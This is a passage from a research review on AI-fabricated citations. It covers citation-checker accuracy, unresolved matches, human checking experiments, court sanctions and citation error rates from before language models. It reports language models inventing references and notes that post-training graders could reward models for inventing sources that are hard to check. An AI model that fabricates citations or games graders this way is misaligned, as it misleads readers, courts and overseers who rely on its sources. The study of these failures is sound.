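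### Books, reports and works in other languages

Dedicated tools have similar trouble. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems with 33. RefChecker caught 32 of these but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, 20, but caught only 18 of the 33 faulty references. HalRef flagged 53 of the 71 sound references.

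Badalova and Mayr attribute the mistakes to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete records and limited database coverage, but do not say how many came from each. They also do not report separate results for books, reports or non-English works. Their figures therefore show that false alarms are common, but not that these kinds of sources cause them.

Citation checkers probably do worse on sources they cannot reach. HalluCiteChecker searches only the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP, which would be little help with a history book or a ministry report. Several other tools rely mainly on Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Zhao and colleagues report that non-English journals and news outlets cause false alarms that often need checking by hand. HALLMARK's main test is little help in measuring this problem because it uses English-language references from machine learning.

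Researchers could measure how often citation checkers flag real sources by running the tools on bibliographies published before 2020, when nearly every cited work was real, and counting the flags separately for articles, books, reports and works in each language. The results would give an estimate of how much each tool overstates fabrication for each kind of source.

### Leaving a citation unresolved

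A checker can also decline to give a verdict. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used this approach in a study aimed at software engineering researchers. They asked four models 144 research questions from six areas, including software engineering and computer science, and looked up the 17,443 resulting citations in Crossref and Semantic Scholar. Each possible match received a score,

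*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*,

where *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement on the year and *v* the similarity of the venues. A score of at least 0.85 counted as existing, a score from 0.60 up to 0.85 as unresolved, and anything lower as fabricated. For example, an invented reference might have a title 75% similar to a real one, half of the same authors, and the correct year and journal. It would score 0.75 and stay unresolved.

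Between 36% and 61% of the citations were unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers then checked 100 citations by hand, including 35 of the unresolved ones. Sixteen of those 35 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unresolved. Counting all unresolved citations as real would therefore have hidden many fabrications, but the evidence did not justify counting them all as fabricated either.

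This scheme handles partial matches better than missing records. It labeled any citation with no possible match as fabricated, so a real thesis absent from both databases could be labeled fabricated too. In the hand check, 29 of the 33 citations labeled fabricated were fabricated, 2 were real and 2 remained unresolved. Such errors might be more common in a sample of reports or theses.

Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details contradict a known record. A person would check a reference missing from just one database. They also tested a two-stage checker, in which a rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model with search tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the checker caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. It would probably do worse elsewhere,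 because the researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the test. The program also leaves more references undecided outside machine learning.

Other designs leave the final decision to people. *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing education papers, found 239 references with no title match in Semantic Scholar, but treated them only as candidates for a hand search. In their audit of computational linguistics papers, Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if they could find no matching work or at least two key details were wrong. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) likewise recommends that universities manually review dissertation references that fail an automated check instead of rejecting them.

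Checking citations by hand removes many false alarms, but even a careful person may be unable to show that an invented internal report doesn't exist. A rule that protects authors who cite real but obscure reports will therefore also protect some who cite invented ones.

How automated checkers treat unresolved citations would also matter if developers used them to grade models during post-training. Penalizing every unresolved citation would discourage models from citing real but unindexed reports, while ignoring them would create the incentive described earlier to invent sources that graders seldom check.

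## Studies of how people check citations

When software leaves a citation unresolved, a person has to decide whether to keep looking. If people check less when checking takes more work, fabricated citations to hard-to-check sources will go unnoticed more often, even if models invent every kind of source at the same rate. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving people fabricated citations that differ in how hard they are to check. Some experiments vary how hard it is to check other kinds of AI answers, and others use invented or irrelevant citations but do not vary the effort of checking them.

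### Mazes with a wrong exit

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five online experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong suggestions.

The first experiment, with 340 people, used easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes. Half the participants saw only the AI's suggestion, and they accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the easy ones. For the other half, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. A wrong path ran through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line, without solving the maze. The highlighting made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes, but it reduced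 the number of wrong answers people accepted in the hard ones, where it saved the most work.

This doesn't measure checking directly, because someone who tried to solve a large maze and failed might also choose the AI's exit. The second experiment is better evidence because it kept the mazes the same and changed only how the AI presented its path. Some people saw the highlighted line, and others read a list of directions such as "left, up, right", which takes longer to follow. People who had the list accepted more wrong answers and did no better than people who saw no path.

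In one version of the third experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error obvious at a glance. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. The fourth experiment changed the reward instead of the effort of checking. In it, 114 people earned a bonus of one cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a similar result from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where cash rewards and feedback on each answer made people defer less to a faulty AI but did not stop them entirely.

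### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. The same reasoning should apply to citations, except that patience is enough to solve any of the mazes in their study but may not be enough to check a citation. Someone who searches an archive for an invented letter may never establish whether it exists.

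Suppose a citation has probability *p* of being fabricated, a check would expose a fabrication with probability *d*, letting one through costs *L*, and the check costs *k*. Checking is then worthwhile only if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

To use invented numbers, suppose 5% of citations are fabricated and each fake that goes unnoticed causes the writer who cited it ten hours of trouble. Looking up a Supreme Court case takes a minute and nearly always exposes a fake, so it saves about 30 minutes on average. Searching for the letter takes two hours and exposes a fake one time in five, so it saves only 6 minutes on average. With these values, searching for the letter would take at least as much time as it saves, whatever the fabrication rate.

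An author may also expect less trouble from the letter, because readers are less likely to expose a citation that they can't check either. The author could drop the letter to avoid the search, but might then lose a real source.

### Cheaper checks

Later studies use tasks closer to checking a citation. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that shows interactive evidence for the answers of web agents, AI systems that browse websites for a user. Over 112 trials, participants verified answers about 45 seconds faster with the interface than without it, and they reported less effort. However, the study required participants to check the answers, so the result does not show that easier checking leads more people to check.

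*Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (Du, 2026) surveyed 432 students who had used AI for learning. Students who found checking burdensome were less motivated to protect themselves against AI errors, and less motivated students had a weaker intention to check. The survey measured intentions at one point in time, so it can't show that this burden changed whether students checked.

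People who check may still get the answer wrong. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and an AI chatbot, found no significant correlation between using a checking tactic and answering correctly. It also found that participants used these tactics more often in tasks where they turned to both tools, which tended to be the harder tasks. If people check most when a question is hard, checking could help them and still show no correlation with correct answers.

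In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers that may be wrong. All 18 measured whether people relied on the answers, but they classed only six as examining whether people checked them. Features that made checking easier, such as links to sources, reduced reliance on wrong answers more consistently than general warnings did. None compared categories of content, so the studies do not show whether people check a claim about a famous case more readily than one about an obscure report.

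To test this directly, researchers would give people reference lists with equal numbers of fabricated citations to free journals and to subscription-only court rulings. The researchers would record which citations people looked up, how long they searched and what they concluded. Including real citations of both kinds would show whether people also reject genuine sources they can't find.

### Trust in citations that few people open

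Even invented citations can make people trust an answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans search results with answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw the answers without references, and others saw them with valid links or with links that were invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

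References raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invalid references raised both as much as valid ones did. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and was significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI.

This experiment did involve false references, but it asked people to rate the answer, not the references. The answer's text did not depend on whether the links were valid, so someone who trusted it despite an invalid link was not necessarily wrong. Still, the links evidently made the answer more credible to people without giving them good reason to trust it.

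In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded how often people looked at a chatbot's citations. They invited 303 people to ask the chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, and others got citations to pages chosen at random from those retrieved for other participants' questions.

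People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When people checked a random citation, their average trust rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may have removed the trust that a random citation added, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check its citations.

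People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. A check meant moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. Most people never did this, although it took about a second and required no subscription, so neither time nor money can be the main reason. They had little at stake, since they were asking questions for a paid study.

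When people check so few citations, the difficulty of checking can have little effect on which fabrications survive. Suppose a model fabricates 50 citations to sources that are easy to check and 50 to sources that are hard to check, and every check catches the fabrication. If casual users check 10% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, about 45 easy and 50 hard fabrications survive. At the catch rates of 80% and 20% in the earlier example, 10 and 40 survive. Checking would therefore skew the surviving fabrications toward hard sources mainly in documents by people who check a lot, such as legal briefs from diligent firms.

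Neither experiment shows how often people open cited links in everyday use. Search companies could measure this, but Li and Aral expect them not to publish experiments on their own designs. Ding and colleagues' figure probably overstates how often participants opened a page, because they could read the web address without clicking.

Sources can also protect people from errors. According to Blanchard and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, whereas explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. This need not conflict with Li and Aral's result. Someone who reads a real source can find that it contradicts a wrong answer, but an invented source has no text to read and makes the answer more credible until someone tries to find it. The same misplaced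 trust could affect post-training if raters prefer answers that list sources, much as in Wen and colleagues' work on misled raters.

### Warnings

Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both. According to Scientific American, the warning made students significantly more likely to verify the source summaries but not the mathematics answers, which they seldom checked.

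Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, and some blamed the time limits, which the researchers had set to imitate real deadlines. The time checking takes and students' trust in AI may therefore each explain part of the result. It is also unclear which check was harder, since checking a summary means reading the source and checking a calculation means redoing it. Any errors in the summaries would be closer to misrepresentation than to fabrication, because the sources were real.

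*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a similar experiment in mathematics with high school students, which also found no benefit from a warning about AI. Some of the students were given a text explaining how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All of them then solved puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this rate.

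The evidence on whether warnings protect people from AI misinformation is mixed. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), an experiment with 208 Korean adults, a warning about hallucination made people less likely to accept false statements from AI. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people in which an advance warning lowered their general trust in AI without significantly reducing the influence of a misleading article. A simple disclaimer did not help either.

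Asking people to check information may work better than telling them to be careful. In *Chat but Verify*, an experiment with 477 people, those who used a chatbot's verification feature found the chatbot's false information less credible. None of these misinformation experiments tested whether people could spot an invented reference. A verification feature may also have nothing to show users when a source is offline or behind a paywall.

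### What people say about checking

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. A quarter said they compared it with other sources.

These figures fit the low rate in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say "sometimes". The survey covered AI errors in general, although one respondent reported receiving "references that didn't exist".

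Some respondents said they didn't check because of the effort involved. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others trusted the AI or used it only for unimportant tasks. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Readers who do this would catch an invented Supreme Court case if they know the field, but an invented trial-court order looks like thousands of real ones they have never heard of. People could therefore check obscure citations less often, even when a search is free.

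Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers about their citation habits, and 39 of the 94 who gave valid responses (41.5%) said they copied references in BibTeX, a standard file format, without checking them. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because most respondents got their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which copies an existing record.

More worryingly, 13 of the 75 AI users (17.3%) cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. They may have confirmed that the papers existed, but they could not have known whether the papers supported their claims.

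Of the 30 respondents who reviewed papers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most fabricated references survive moderation and journal review. Reviewers also have little reason to think checking is their job, since 91.5% of all respondents held authors primarily responsible for accurate citations.

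Xu and colleagues note that a paper may have 30 to 50 references. If each takes five minutes to check, a reviewer would need more than three hours to check a list of 40. The survey does not show which references reviewers skip, so we can't tell whether they avoid the ones that are hard to check or hardly check any. It is also small, and respondents may have overstated how carefully they check.

### Librarians, lawyers and people without either

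Experts can often recover a real source from a bad citation. In the barristers' magazine Counsel, law librarians describe sorting out jumbled years and volume numbers, decoding abbreviations and correcting misheard names until they find the case. An invented citation often looks more correct than a garbled real one, but these methods find no case behind it. The librarians tried every tool they had before concluding that one case did not exist.

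The librarians also point out that many people start with free AI tools because they don't have immediate access to a law library or its databases. According to UNC Law Library, people without lawyers account for about 60% of the 1,058 United States cases that Charlotin's database listed at the start of June 2026, and lawyers account for the rest.

These shares show that professional training and access are not enough to make people check citations. Many lawyers can look up a case in minutes, and the penalties for filing a fake one can be severe. Yet Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". The shares don't show that people without lawyers check less, because nobody has adjusted them for how many filings each group wrote with AI.

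Even a subscription database can mislead a careful searcher. In June 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links to other invented cases, then removed the text and added disclaimers within days. Both services have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation. A searcher who saw a working link might not have opened the case.

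Courts have responded mostly by increasing the penalties for not checking. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require people to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The rule gives everyone a stronger reason to check but doesn't make checking easier. If a decision has only a Westlaw number, complying is harder for someone without a subscription than for a large firm.

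### Errors before language models

People cited sources incorrectly long before chatbots existed. Xu and colleagues describe early studies that found wrong names, years and page numbers, and references to sources that did not exist. They also cite an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without consulting the original.

Their own audit gives a rough baseline for human error. In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of AI and computer security papers had at least one invalid citation. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so people presumably made nearly all the errors from 2020 to 2022. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. If human habits had not changed, a little over half of the papers affected that year would probably have had an invalid citation even without language models.

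These figures include garbled titles and untraceable works as well as fabrications. The audit compared only titles, so it did not measure how often people misquoted or misrepresented real sources, errors that could have been much more common.

A quick search would have caught some human errors. For example, sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a 2020 paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. Xu and colleagues traced the mistake's probable origin to a "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews. The error apparently spread because authors trusted the ready-made reference, much as they might trust one from a chatbot.

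Xu and colleagues suggest that other invalid citations from before language models referred to literature with restricted access. If so, hard-to-access sources were already overrepresented among untraceable citations when people wrote the references themselves. But these citations may have been correct, and untraceable only because the researchers lacked access to the sources.

Researchers could sort the invalid citations from 2020 to 2022 by type of source, and check those to restricted sources with help from the institutions that hold them. This would show whether people also made more errors where checking was harder.
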